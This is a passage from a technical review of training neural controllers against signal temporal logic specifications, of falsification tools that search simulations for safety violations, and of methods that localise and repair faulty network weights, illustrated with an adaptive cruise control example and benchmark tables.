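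On the easier version, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the baselines were competitive on only one of the arms. On the harder version, the baselines got much worse, while the reward machines stayed at or near the optimum. The published curves look somewhat better than the raw results because the smoothing first takes the highest value among neighbouring evaluations. This applies to all methods, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the reward machines and the baselines.

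The memory is also limited to 50 entries in the experiments, and the machine discards any further ones along with their reward. The cruise control runs at ten steps a second, so a five-second lapse would fill all 50, although a single counter would be enough for this rule. The method is best suited to formulas with deadlines that start repeatedly during a run, as long as few of them overlap.

### Machines designed by hand

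In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), an engineer designs the stages of the task and the reward for each, and short STL formulas determine when the reward machine moves from one stage to the next.

In a grid world, an agent had to fetch a key and then open a door. On the largest grid, 12 by 12 cells, the average reward over five training runs per method was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The spread of the ordinary runs shows that one solved the task and four failed completely. On the 7 by 7 grid, there was no difference between the two methods.

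In their cart-pole task, the cart had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some controllers never left A because staying there already earned 2 points per step. The researchers wrote a formula for this behaviour (the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200) and ended every training run that satisfied it. In all ten repetitions of the training, the controller then learned the full task.

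The third experiment, on a simulated motorway, rewarded speed and use of the right-hand lane and penalised tailgating and collisions. Changing one penalty changed how often the car satisfied the formula for the right-hand lane. The machine makes the reward easier to read and correct, but the designer still chooses the weights, so this version provides no guarantee. This version suits tasks whose stages an engineer can list.

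### Turning a formula into timed subgoals

A formula such as "reach A and reach B, each within 160 steps" doesn't specify when to reach each region or which to visit first. Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO) chooses these times before each run, for example A at step 35 and B at step 120, so the network has one goal at a time. Its reward includes the distance to the current goal, a bonus for each goal reached, a penalty for entering a forbidden region, and the STL score at the end. A critic, trained alongside the controller, estimates which schedules are promising and directs training towards them.

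Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on ten tasks for each of five simulated systems, with seven training runs per task. On the point robot, TGPO succeeded in 87.5 per cent of tests, compared with 84.1 per cent for the best baseline, which gives the network recent history as input. TGPO reached 86.5 per cent on the quadrotor and 61.6 per cent on the four-legged robot, while most baselines stayed below 10 per cent on both. The test procedure favoured the baselines because they had ten attempts from every starting state and could keep the one with the best STL score, while TGPO chose a schedule with its critic and had one attempt.

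On the point robot, they also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Reward | Extra inputs | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STL score only | time and progress | 11.7 |
| STL score and penalty | time and progress | 46.9 |
| STL score, penalty and distance to the goal | time and progress | 84.6 |
| STL score, penalty and distance to the goal | time | 47.5 |
| STL score, penalty and distance to the goal | none | 11.4 |
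| Full method | time and progress | 89.0 |

The distance to the goal accounts for most of the improvement, but it is almost useless without memory. Adding it also makes the reward a weighted sum again, so the controller with the highest reward may not be the one that satisfies the formula most often. Meng and colleagues say they have no guarantee that training finds the best controller.

TGPO also doesn't handle formulas that contain "or" or have the form "always eventually". The cruise control's recovery rule is an "always eventually" formula, so a reward machine would suit it better. TGPO suits tasks with a handful of goals to reach by certain times, and the tests went up to five such times. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) takes on a task with an "or", in which a drone has to knock away any two of five pillars within ten seconds without toppling what they support.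 The formula leaves open which of the ten possible pairs to choose. The paper shows a successful flight by the trained controller.

### Value functions built from minima

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the sum of future rewards. For an "always" requirement, the useful quantity is the best worst-case margin that the controller can still achieve from the current state. With m for the margin in state x, u for the command and f for the plant, this value V satisfies

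V(x) = min( m(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) )

A large margin later cannot make up for a negative one now, because nothing is added up.

Suppose the ego car is driving at 25 m/s with a gap of 50 m, so the margin is 5 m, and it can brake at 3 m/s² without delay. If the lead car holds 20 m/s, the margin under full braking falls only slightly, to 4.9 m, so V is 4.9. If the lead car holds 10 m/s, the current margin is still 5 m, but it will fall to −14.4 m even under full braking, so V is −14.4. A controller that uses V would have avoided this state.

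For other requirements, choosing the state with the highest value is not always enough. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, where the command determines the next state. The task is to reach state 1 eventually. Since the controller can always reach 1 in the next step, staying in 0 has the same value as moving to 1. A controller that picks any command with the highest value may therefore stay in 0 forever, even though no single choice looks like a mistake.

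They solve this by adding a countdown and choosing the shortest time in which the best score is still possible. They prove that the resulting controllers achieve the highest possible robustness for a broad class of formulas, including many combinations of "until" and "always". The class excludes some formulas with several time operators inside an "always".

This is the strongest guarantee of any method in this section, but it applies only to an exact value function and a plant without randomness. A neural network that approximates V does not have this guarantee. So and colleagues demonstrate the method on a grid with two agents and on one small drone, but do not report success rates. The method is a good choice when the model is reliable and small enough to compute V accurately.

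In traffic, the lead car's driver also influences the outcome. Treating her as an opponent who always does the worst thing possible turns the problem into a game. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) shows how to compute the value of a sequence of goals in such games one goal at a time, working backwards from the last. This works if the safety constraints do not become stricter after the system reaches a goal.

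### Limits with Lagrange multipliers

Most of these methods still combine safety and performance in one number when the system also has to be fast or comfortable. Meng and Fan, for instance, add a performance term to their STL term and have to choose a weight. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps them apart. It maximises the average reward J on the condition that the average safety cost C stays below a limit d. Training usually works with the combined quantity

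J − λ (C − d)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that adjusts itself. After each round of training, λ rises if the cost was above the limit and falls if it was below, though never under zero. The designer chooses the acceptable violation rate, which a safety analysis can supply, and does not have to guess the right penalty.

In the reward examples, the fast controller earns 48.3 and violates the requirement in 1 run out of 100, while the cautious one earns 40 and never violates it. If each run with a violation is penalized by λ, the cautious controller becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 830. Suppose the limit is 1 violation in 1,000 runs, and λ changes each round by 10,000 times the difference between the violation rate and the limit. With the fast controller, λ then rises by 90 per round and passes 830 after ten rounds. The cautious controller is now the better choice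 and its violation rate is below the limit, so λ falls by 10 per round until the fast controller becomes the better choice again for one round.

Over many rounds, the average violation rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, but a controller taken from the wrong round violates the requirement ten times as often. A network can also settle between such extremes, and engineers can change λ more slowly, but they still have to test the particular network they intend to use. The test needs enough runs to measure the violation rate, because at 1 in 1,000 most batches of 100 runs would contain no violation.

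A single multiplier controls only the overall average. If a fifth of a car's drives are in the city, it could meet a limit of 1 per cent by violating the requirement in 5 per cent of city drives and never on the motorway. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, a method for requirements in linear temporal logic that uses a separate network to set the multiplier according to the current state. GenZ-LTL breaks each formula into steps of the form "reach this while avoiding those" and trains one controller to carry out any such step. *Jaxolotl* (2026) describes the cost as an estimate of the probability of ever entering a forbidden state, so a long violation counts no more than a short one, as in an "always" formula.

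### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They are pretrained largely by imitation, and household tasks such as clearing a table rarely come with an STL formula. Constrained training needs only a cost for unsafe events, such as knocking over something fragile. SafeVLA (2025) applies constrained reinforcement learning to such a model and measures safety by cumulative cost, which adds up the unsafe events in a run.

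Cumulative cost is useful for comparing two versions of a robot, but it doesn't give the share of runs that violate a requirement. Suppose robot A touches a vase for one step in each of 100 runs, while robot B touches it for 50 steps in each of two runs and never in the other 98. If each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, both average 1 per run. But A violates the requirement "never touch the vase" in every run, and B violates it in 2 per cent of runs. Cumulative cost can therefore fall a lot because violations get shorter, even if as many runs fail as before. For a safety requirement, researchers should also report the share of runs with at least one violation.

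### What a high success rate leaves unproved

After training with any of these methods, engineers usually have a satisfaction rate on sampled runs, and they should check what it measures. Meng and Fan's accuracy of 0.96 is the share of short segments that satisfy the formula, with a new segment starting at every step. A run of 100 steps therefore has about four failing segments on average. These failures could be spread evenly, so that every run contains some, or concentrated in a few runs, leaving up to 96 per cent of runs without any.

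A controller that passes every whole run in a test can also still fail on others. Bozkurt and colleagues evaluated each controller on 100 runs. A controller that fails on 3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 independent runs. With 512 runs, the number of starting states in the TGPO tests, a controller that fails on 0.6 per cent of runs has about the same chance of passing them all. For a cruise control with 50-second runs, a 0.6 per cent failure rate means that about one in three hours of driving would include a violation.

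These figures also assume that the test runs resemble real use. If the lead car in the simulation never brakes harder than 1 m/s², as in Lyu and colleagues' driving patterns, even a million successful runs don't show how the controller would handle an emergency stop. Some researchers train the network together with a barrier function, which can provide a proof of safety for every state in a stated region if a separate check confirms that the function is valid. Without such a proof, engineers can search deliberately for failing runs instead of waiting for random tests to produce them.

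## Searching for violations in simulation

This deliberate search is called falsification. A program chooses an input for the closed loop, such as the way the lead car drives, simulates the run and computes its STL score. It then uses the scores so far to choose inputs that may score lower. A single negative score shows that the simulated system violates its specification, but a search that finds none is much harder to interpret.

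### The falsification loop

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Propose an input signal, at first a random one from a stated range.
2. Simulate the closed loop with this input.
3. Compute the robustness of the run.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop and return the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise use the scores so far to propose another input, and repeat until the budget of time or simulations runs out.

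The program only has to run the simulation and read the signals, so it needs no information about the network or the plant.

Suppose both cars in the cruise-control example drive at 25 m/s with a gap of 50 m. The lead car then brakes at a constant rate for some time and holds its new speed. The input consists of two numbers, the braking rate (at most 3 m/s²) and the duration. Suppose also that the network has learned to hold its speed until the gap falls below 48 m, and then to brake at 2 m/s² until the speeds match. The search program doesn't know this. Ignoring the lag, four runs might look like this:

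| Run | Lead car's braking | Duration | Score | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m/s² | 4 s | 3.0 | starts here |
| 2 | 2.5 m/s² | 3 s | 1.2 | continues from here |
| 3 | 2.5 m/s² | 2 s | 2.5 | goes back to run 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 m/s² | 4 s | −0.6 | stops and reports a violation |

In run 4, the ego car begins to brake after 1.3 seconds, when the lead car is already 3.2 m/s slower. The lead car keeps braking harder than the ego car for another 2.7 seconds, and the ego car ends up 0.6 m too close. If the network had braked at the permitted 3 m/s² from the same moment, the run would have scored 3, so the violation is due to the network.

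The search's jump from 1 to 2.5 m/s² was lucky. With this network, almost every braking rate up to about 1.9 m/s² gives a score of exactly 3, however long the lead car brakes. A program that tries only small changes to run 1 therefore gets the same score each time, with no indication that harder braking is worth trying.

### Choosing the algorithm and the input

Search algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid getting stuck in local minima. Simulated annealing changes the current input at random and always accepts a change that lowers the score. It accepts a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. At T = 1, it accepts a rise of 1.2 about 30 per cent of the time, and at T = 0.1 less than once in 100,000 tries. It therefore explores widely at first and rarely accepts a higher score later. CMA-ES, an evolutionary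 algorithm, draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest scores.

Engineers also have to decide how to describe the input. The lead car's acceleration over 50 seconds, with a new value every 0.1 s, consists of 500 numbers, which is a very large space to search with a few hundred simulations. If the acceleration can change only every five seconds, ten numbers are enough. But the lead car then can't brake for one second, release the brake and brake again, so the search can't find a violation that requires this pattern.

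### When one condition hides another

The cruise-control score is the smaller of the gap margin and the speed margin. If the ego car drives at 29.5 m/s, the speed margin is 0.5. A change in the lead car's driving that cuts the gap margin from 5 m to 1 m leaves the score at 0.5, so the search does not favor that change. The search may therefore find many speeding violations without finding that the car also follows too closely.

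*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on a simulated car that had to stay within 2 m of the centre line and within 90° of the road's direction. Counting left and right separately, this makes four conditions. In 50 trials, the falsification tool PSY-TaLiRo found violations of both angle conditions but of neither distance condition.

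Shi and colleagues split the formula and search for a violation of one condition at a time. With probability ε, the program picks a condition at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the lowest score so far. They tried eleven values of ε on eight systems. On average across the systems, the program found violations of 59 per cent of the conditions at ε = 0, where it always picks the lowest score, 89 per cent at 0.9 and 81 per cent at 1. The best setting therefore picks at random nine times in ten. They chose 0.9 using the same systems as in their main experiments, so it may not be the best value elsewhere.

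### The nine-system benchmark

Song and colleagues tested existing falsification tools on the neural controllers in their 2022 benchmark of nine systems. Besides the cruise control, the benchmark contains a lane-keeping assistant, a parking system, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, an engine fuel control system, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each system came with a conventional controller, and the researchers trained one or more networks for it by reinforcement learning.

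They first ran every controller on 100 random inputs and checked up to five kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Conventional controllers | Neural controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety limit | as good as or better than the networks in 7 of 9 systems | good in 6 of 9 |
| Small average deviation from the target | good in 5 of 9 | good in 7 of 9 |
| Small maximum deviation | good in 5 of 9 | good in 6 of 9 |
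| Reaching and holding a steady state | good except in the condenser and the water tank | good in all systems tested |
| Recovery from disturbances | good except in parking | good except for one parking network |

The fifth requirement was that the system keeps moving, to catch controllers that stay safe by doing nothing. All of them passed.

The networks did better in the condenser and the water tank, where the conventional controllers briefly overshot the limit. They did worse in the parking system and the wind turbine, which have several control outputs or many requirements. One parking network recovered well from disturbances but broke the hard safety limit. Song and colleagues suspect the reward is the cause, because rewarding some requirements can overshadow the others.

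In every system, at least one controller never broke the hard safety limit in the random tests. To test the controllers harder, the researchers used two falsification tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, with two search algorithms each. Each search algorithm had 30 attempts per controller, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. The table shows how many attempts found a violation in the cruise control and the fuel control. DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and A2C are the reinforcement learning algorithms used to train the networks.

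| Controller | Breach, Nelder-Mead | Breach, CMA-ES | S-TaLiRo, simulated annealing | S-TaLiRo, SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
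| Fuel control, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the four algorithms found no violations in at least one controller where another algorithm did. On the TD3 cruise control, S-TaLiRo found no violation in 60 attempts, while Breach found one in 41 of 60, so a team that used only S-TaLiRo would have missed them.

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for neural controllers. But Breach also failed completely on the conventional fuel controller, so their results support a slightly different conclusion, that no algorithm is reliable on its own. No algorithm found a violation in any of the three reactor networks, although 118 of 120 attempts found one in the conventional reactor controller. The networks may have been safe, or the searches may have been too weak to find their violations.

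In a third experiment, the researchers combined a conventional and a neural controller in four of the systems. One version switched between them according to the situation, another averaged their commands, and a third chose between them at random, either every 0.1 s or every second. The table adds up the successful attempts of all four algorithms, out of 120:

| System | Conventional | Switch by situation | Average | Random, every 0.1 s | Random, every second |
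|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 21 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Fuel control | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Reactor | 118 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 90 |

In the fourth system, the water tank, no attempt made any of the combinations violate its specification. Song and colleagues recommend switching by situation because it did best in most cases when they considered all their measures. But averaging resisted falsification at least as well in all four systems. In the reactor, the neural controllers alone did at least as well as any combination, so adding a second controller doesn't always make a system safer.

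Later researchers have tried to adapt the search to neural networks. Some methods use the activity of the network's neurons to guide it. Two others, Synthify and Mosaic, still treat the controller as a black box but build a simpler model to guide the search.

### Synthify: searching on a simple copy of the network

Running a network thousands of times takes time. When Shi and colleagues ran PSY-TaLiRo on the simulated car, the network accounted for 79 per cent of the running time and the plant for 14 per cent. Their tool Synthify therefore replaces the network during the search with a formula such as

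steering = 0.207 × angle − 0.313 × distance − 0.272

Synthify starts with random coefficients, adds random noise to them many times, and shifts them towards the versions whose output is closest to the network's. It then picks a condition with the ε rule and searches for a violation by simulated annealing, using the formula as the controller. If it finds one, it repeats the run with the real network. If the violation disappears, Synthify uses that run to adjust the coefficients and continues searching. Otherwise, it reports the violation.

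The eight test systems were a cart with a pole, a pendulum, a quadcopter, the self-driving car, a lane keeper, platoons of four and eight cars, and an oscillator. PSY-TaLiRo, which also used simulated annealing, served as the baseline. The averages over ten repetitions were:

| Measure | PSY-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that found a violation, out of 50 | 54.5% | 100% |
| Violations found in 10 minutes | 42 | 330 |
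| Time per violation (five systems) | 33.2 s | 2.6 s |
| Conditions with at least one violation | 35.3% | 83.9% |

PSY-TaLiRo found no violations in the pendulum, the lane keeper or the eight-car platoon. Synthify also did better when the car had to return to within 2 m of the centre line within 20 steps, a version of the car's requirement that resembles the cruise control's recovery rule. Synthify found violations of it in all trials, and PSY-TaLiRo did so in two thirds.

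Synthify's success rate fell to 51.7 per cent when Shi and colleagues removed the simple formula. The number of trials stayed the same, so speed can't explain the drop. One possible reason is that the score changes more smoothly with a linear controller, which gives simulated annealing a clearer direction.

On average, the formulas' outputs differed from the network's by 19 per cent of the output range, which for the cruise control would be almost 1 m/s². Shi and colleagues consider this a strong match. It would be a poor match if the formula were to replace the network as the controller, but it matters less for Synthify, because the tool checks each violation with the real network and discarded only about two per system. The check doesn't catch the opposite error, where the network fails on an input that the formula handles well. The experiments can't measure how often this happens, because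 they left out seven systems in which earlier work had found no violations.

The speed advantage depends on the network being slow compared with the plant. The test networks had 440 to 1,200 neurons. The imitation networks that Lyu and colleagues trained for the cruise control have only a few hundred weights, so replacing them would probably save little time. Shi and colleagues also say the method is not yet suited to controllers with image inputs, because the formula would need far too many coefficients.

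### Mosaic: searching with a map of dangerous states

*Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) addresses searches that get stuck. Its tool simulates 20,000 random runs and compresses each recorded state to three numbers. It divides the range of each number into ten intervals, which gives up to 1,000 cells, and further splits any cell that contains both safe and unsafe states. A cell counts as unsafe if any state in it has a score below a threshold. The tool also counts how often the system moves from one cell to another under a given command in the recorded runs. The result is a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next cell for each command.

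The search alternates between this map and the real simulation. Mosaic improves an input step by step, as other falsifiers do. After each simulation, it looks up which cell the system was in after five seconds. It then uses a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, to check whether the system has a more than 80 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell within the next ten steps. If so, Mosaic adds the input to a queue of starting points for further searches.

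Xie and colleagues tested Mosaic on the cruise control, the fuel control and the reactor, with nine networks and 16 combinations of network and requirement. The baselines were random sampling, Breach with CMA-ES, and a variant of Mosaic that picks new starting points at random instead of consulting the map. They report that Mosaic was best in 13 of the 16 cases. For two networks that imitate the conventional cruise control, the successes out of 30 attempts were:

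| Requirement and network | Random | Breach | Variant without the map | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance, network 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Safe distance, network 2 | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| Recovery within 5 s, network 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Recovery within 5 s, network 2 | 0 | 21 | 18 | 22 |

In total, Breach succeeded 25 times, the variant 56 times and Mosaic 67 times. Most of the improvement over Breach therefore comes from restarting the search in new places, and the map adds the rest. For the safe distance with network 1, even random sampling did better than Breach.

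The results for the three cruise-control networks trained by reinforcement learning are less certain. Mosaic's average times and simulation counts for these networks on the recovery rule match those for the variant on the safe distance to the decimal, though in a different order. This looks like a copying error. The figures are from the 2023 preprint, and a journal version followed in 2026.

The map also requires 20,000 simulations before the guided search begins, while a successful search took only about 50 to 110 in most cases. If the threshold for an unsafe cell is zero, as it appears to be in these experiments, the map can contain an unsafe cell only if one of the random runs already violated the requirement used to build it. Engineers would then have a counterexample to that requirement before starting the guided search. The map could still help them find more violations of the same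 requirement, or violations of related ones.

### Comparing the tools

No test has compared Synthify and Mosaic directly. Shi and colleagues left Mosaic and Breach out of their comparison because those tools work with MATLAB models, while their own test systems are written in Python. The success rates of Synthify and Mosaic come from different systems and budgets, so they don't show which method is better.

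ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify such systems, has a falsification category where tools work on shared models. The models in the 2019 round included at least one with a neural controller. PSY-TaLiRo won a prize in the 2022 round. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (July 2026) presents the most recent round. Gaaloul (2025), whose research project aims to improve falsification for AI-enabled systems, still lists the lack of benchmarks among the main challenges.

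### How a search can mislead

An inaccurate simulator can miss real violations or report false ones. The four runs in the first table ignored the lag between command and braking. If the real brakes respond half a second late, run 2, which passed with a score of 1.2, fails with −2.5. Conversely, a simulator whose brakes are too weak can produce violations that the real car would avoid. Engineers can check a reported violation by repeating the run in a more detailed simulator or on a test track. They can't check for missed violations this way, because they don't know which runs to repeat.

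A search also tends to push inputs to the limits of their allowed ranges. If the lead car may brake at 8 m/s², the search will soon find a crash that no controller with a braking limit of 3 m/s² could have prevented. Limiting the lead car's braking to 1 m/s² doesn't guarantee sensible inputs either, because a car that starts at 25 m/s and brakes at this rate for 50 seconds would end up driving backwards at 25 m/s unless the simulation stops it at zero. The engineers therefore have to limit combinations of values as well as single values, or check every counterexample against the operating conditions afterwards, as Bennaceur and colleagues did in their driving simulator.

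A search with limits that are too narrow will miss real violations, such as run 4 in the walk-through, which a search limited to 1 m/s² would never try. The threshold in the formula matters just as much. In the benchmark by Song and colleagues, the reactor's error had to stay below 0.5, and no search algorithm found a violation with any of the three networks. Xie and colleagues used a limit of 0.35 for the same reactor, over a slightly shorter period. They tested a network trained by the same algorithm as one of those three, and random sampling found a violation in all 30 attempts, after 24 simulations on average. In the earlier benchmark, the lowest score found in each search would have given the engineers a better idea of how close the reactor came to its limit than the number of failed attempts did.

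When a guided search runs several thousand simulations without finding a violation, the usual statistics for passed tests don't apply directly, because the runs are not independent samples of normal driving. S-TaLiRo found no violation by the TD3 cruise control in any attempt, but Breach with Nelder-Mead then found one after about 108 simulations on average. An engineer who reports that a search found nothing should therefore also state the algorithm, the budget, the input range and how the inputs could vary.

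## Tracing a violation to the network's weights and repairing them

Once a search has found failing runs, engineers have to change the controller. Because a neural controller consists of weights rather than lines of code, they first need fault localisation, which ranks the weights by how likely they are to have caused the violation. Repair then changes the suspect weights so that the failing runs pass and the passing runs still pass.

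### Why tools for image classifiers don't carry over

Arachne, a tool by Sohn and colleagues, repairs image classifiers. It takes images that the network has misclassified, uses the correct labels to identify which weights contributed most to the errors, and searches for better values for those weights.

Control commands have no such labels, and a violation results from a sequence of them. In the failing run from the falsification example, the lead car brakes at 2.5 m/s² for four seconds, and the ego car comes too close after about 4.1 seconds. By then the network has issued about 41 commands, first for zero acceleration for 1.3 seconds and then for braking at 2 m/s². Evaluating the STL formula on this run detects the violation but doesn't identify which commands caused it.

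### SpectAcle: comparing failing with passing runs

SpectAcle is based on an idea from software testing, where a line of code is suspicious if failing tests execute it often and passing tests rarely do. A network uses almost all its weights for every command, so Lyu and colleagues count a weight as active only when it strongly influences the command. The method has four steps.

1. Run the tests. For a failing run, keep only the commands before the violation begins. For a passing run, keep them all.
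2. For every command, calculate each weight's influence. This is the share of its neuron's input that comes through the weight, multiplied by the effect of the neuron's output on the command, without the sign. If a weight supplies a quarter of the input, and raising the neuron's output by 1 raises the acceleration by 0.8 m/s², the influence is 0.2.
3. In each layer, count the weights with the greatest influence as active. Add up how often each weight is active in failing runs and in passing runs.
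4. Turn these counts into a score and rank the weights by it.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two weights and two runs of four time steps, one of which fails after the third:

| | Passing run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of weight A | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 1.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Influence of weight B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.9, 2.3 |

If only the more influential weight counts as active, A is active in three steps of the passing run and B in one. In the failing run, B is active in all three steps. The failing run is shorter, so the method multiplies its counts by 4/3 to give both runs equal importance. This raises B's count in that run from three to four.

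The scoring formula that worked best in the experiments is called Kulczynski2:

score = ½ × ( F / (F + N) + F / (F + P) )

Here F is the number of steps in failing runs where the weight is active, N the number of steps in failing runs where it is inactive, and P the number of steps in passing runs where it is active. Weight B scores ½ × (4/4 + 4/5) = 0.9 and weight A scores 0, so B is the suspect.

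One version of SpectAcle gives every command before the violation equal weight. Another gives the last of these commands a weight of 1 and the first a weight of 0.08, on the assumption that the mistake probably happened shortly before the violation. The second version did better in 63 per cent of the comparisons and worse in 32 per cent.

### How good the ranking is

To measure this, Lyu and colleagues needed controllers with known faults. They paired nine networks for four plants (the cruise control, the fuel control, a steam condenser and a water tank) with specifications, which gave 13 systems. Each system passed all of its 100 tests. They then changed between one and five weights at random and kept the altered version if it passed between 10 and 90 per cent of the tests. This produced 6,067 faulty versions.

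The main measure is the average share of the changed weights that SpectAcle finds as its list of suspects grows from nothing to 20 per cent of the network. Picking weights at random scores 10 per cent. With Kulczynski2 and the best general setting, SpectAcle scored between 15 and 61 per cent across the systems, averaging 31. The two highest results came from the steam condenser, while the four cruise-control systems scored between 15 and 31. For the larger cruise-control network with the recovery rule, a simpler method that counts every weight with any influence scored 27 per cent, better than any version of SpectAcle.

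The lists also contain many weights that are not faulty. For the smaller cruise-control network and the main specification, these made up an average of 92 per cent of the listed weights, compared with 94 per cent for random lists. Even a perfect method would average 75 per cent, because the lists soon grow longer than the number of faults. The article's conclusion that SpectAcle "can detect most of the faults" therefore holds only for long lists, which leave the engineer with many weights to check.

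The analysis is fast, though, taking about five minutes on average to run the tests and about four for the rest. Lyu and colleagues also tried to repair 12 of the faulty versions by searching for new values for the listed weights. Afterwards, 11 of them passed all 100 tests, and the other's pass rate rose from 53 to 82 per cent. But for each version they had chosen the settings that gave the shortest list containing every changed weight, and an engineer who doesn't know which weights were changed can't make that choice.

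### Ranking neurons by their activity over time

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, rank whole neurons instead of single weights. Their method, Tactical, evaluates each neuron by how its output changes during a run. They tried eight criteria for counting a neuron as active. Some require its output to exceed a threshold, or to be among the highest in its layer, either for a moment or for a set period. Others require the output to rise or fall by a certain amount within a short time, or to do so steadily. Tactical then counts the failing and passing runs in which each neuron was active, and scores the neurons much as SpectAcle scores weights.

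The researchers built 3,504 faulty versions of 12 systems, each with one to three changed weights. They used a fifth of these to choose the settings and the rest for the comparison. The best criterion was a rise in the neuron's output within 1.5 seconds. With it, they found 21 per cent of the faulty neurons on a measure like SpectAcle's, where random picking again scores 10 per cent. Criteria based on a falling output did worse, perhaps because the neuron is losing influence at that moment.

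Tactical's 21 per cent isn't directly comparable with SpectAcle's 31 per cent, because a neuron is a larger target than a weight and Tactical's figure is an average over seven scoring formulas, including poor ones. One weakness of Tactical is that it counts a neuron as active for the entire run even if the neuron meets the criterion only once. In a 50-second drive, a neuron that responds to braking will probably do so at some point whether the run passes or fails, in which case its counts don't help locate the fault. This may explain why the best criterion did no better than chance on one of the steam-condenser networks.

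The two studies' results also conflict on which scoring formula is best. The Tarantula formula was the worst of five in SpectAcle and the best of seven in Tactical, so an engineer with a new system has little basis for choosing a formula.

### ContrRep: searching for new values

ContrRep, the tool used for both sets of trial repairs, takes a list of suspect weights and searches for values that make more tests pass. Lyu and colleagues use differential evolution, which maintains a population of candidates, each a complete set of new values for the suspect weights. To improve a candidate, the algorithm takes the difference between two others, adds a multiple of it to a third, and mixes the result with the original. It keeps the new version if it scores better. The score is the share of tests in which the closed loop meets the STL formula, so the search doesn't require the right command for any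 situation.

This score is coarse. It doesn't change when a candidate raises a failing run from −3 to −0.1 or lowers a passing run from 5 to 0.1.

Each weight may move only between half and twice its current value, so it can't change sign. Suppose a fault has changed a weight from 0.4 to −0.9. The search can try only values between −1.8 and −0.45, so it can't restore the original. Any successful repair has to adjust other weights to compensate.

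The search also needs a lot of simulation. For ten suspect weights, Lyu and colleagues used 50 candidates, 50 generations and 100 tests:

50 × 50 × 100 = 250,000 simulations

Adjusting ten weights takes 250,000 simulations, 25 times as many as the 10,000 simulated drives used to train the imitation networks in the SpectAcle study. In that study, 100 cruise-control tests took about five and a half minutes. At that speed, a single repair would take more than nine days, though engineers could shorten it by running simulations in parallel and not recording every neuron's output.

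The four test systems were two cruise controls and two fuel controls. Each network had passed 100 out of 100 tests before the researchers changed ten of its weights at random. ContrRep then received either exactly those ten weights, or the ten plus two or four correct ones to imitate an imprecise localisation. The table gives the share of tests passed in per cent, averaged over ten repairs:

| System | Before repair | Ten faulty weights | Two correct ones added | Four correct ones added |
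|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 450 weights | 20 | 81 | 84 | 92 |
| Cruise control, 1,800 weights | 24 | 81 | 81 | 73 |
| Fuel control, 450 weights | 52 | 72 | 78 | 83 |
| Fuel control, 675 weights | 35 | 73 | 44 | 60 |

Adding correct weights to the list of suspects helped repair the two smaller networks. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the population size, which grows with the number of suspects and allows a wider search. But even a list with four correct weights among 14 has a much smaller share of them than SpectAcle's lists, where they usually make up over 90 per cent of the entries.

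In the cruise control, the repairs broke almost none of the tests that had passed before. In the larger fuel-control network, they broke 16 per cent of them with the exact list, 35 per cent with two extra weights and 36 per cent with four. With four extra weights, ContrRep repaired about 24 of the 65 failing tests and broke about 13 of the 35 passing ones. That would leave a pass rate of 46 per cent, but the table gives 60, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

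All these pass rates come from the same 100 tests that guided the search. The search may have fitted a repaired controller to these particular drives, and only new tests can show whether the controller also handles other drives.

A faster version sorts the failing tests by score and starts with the narrowest failure. If a candidate doesn't repair that one, the program skips the worse ones, on the assumption that the candidate won't repair them either. It also starts with the narrowest of the passing tests, and as soon as one still passes, it counts all the safer ones as passing too. The faster version needed 16 to 57 per cent as many simulations as the full search, so the largest saving was a factor of about six, although Lyu and colleagues describe the saving as an order of magnitude in seven of the 12 settings. The pass rate was a few points lower in most settings and 22 points lower in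 the worst case. In one cruise-control setting it was 3 points higher, apparently because the faster version favours candidates that repair the easy failures first, and these turned out to be better starting points.

### Injected faults and faults from training

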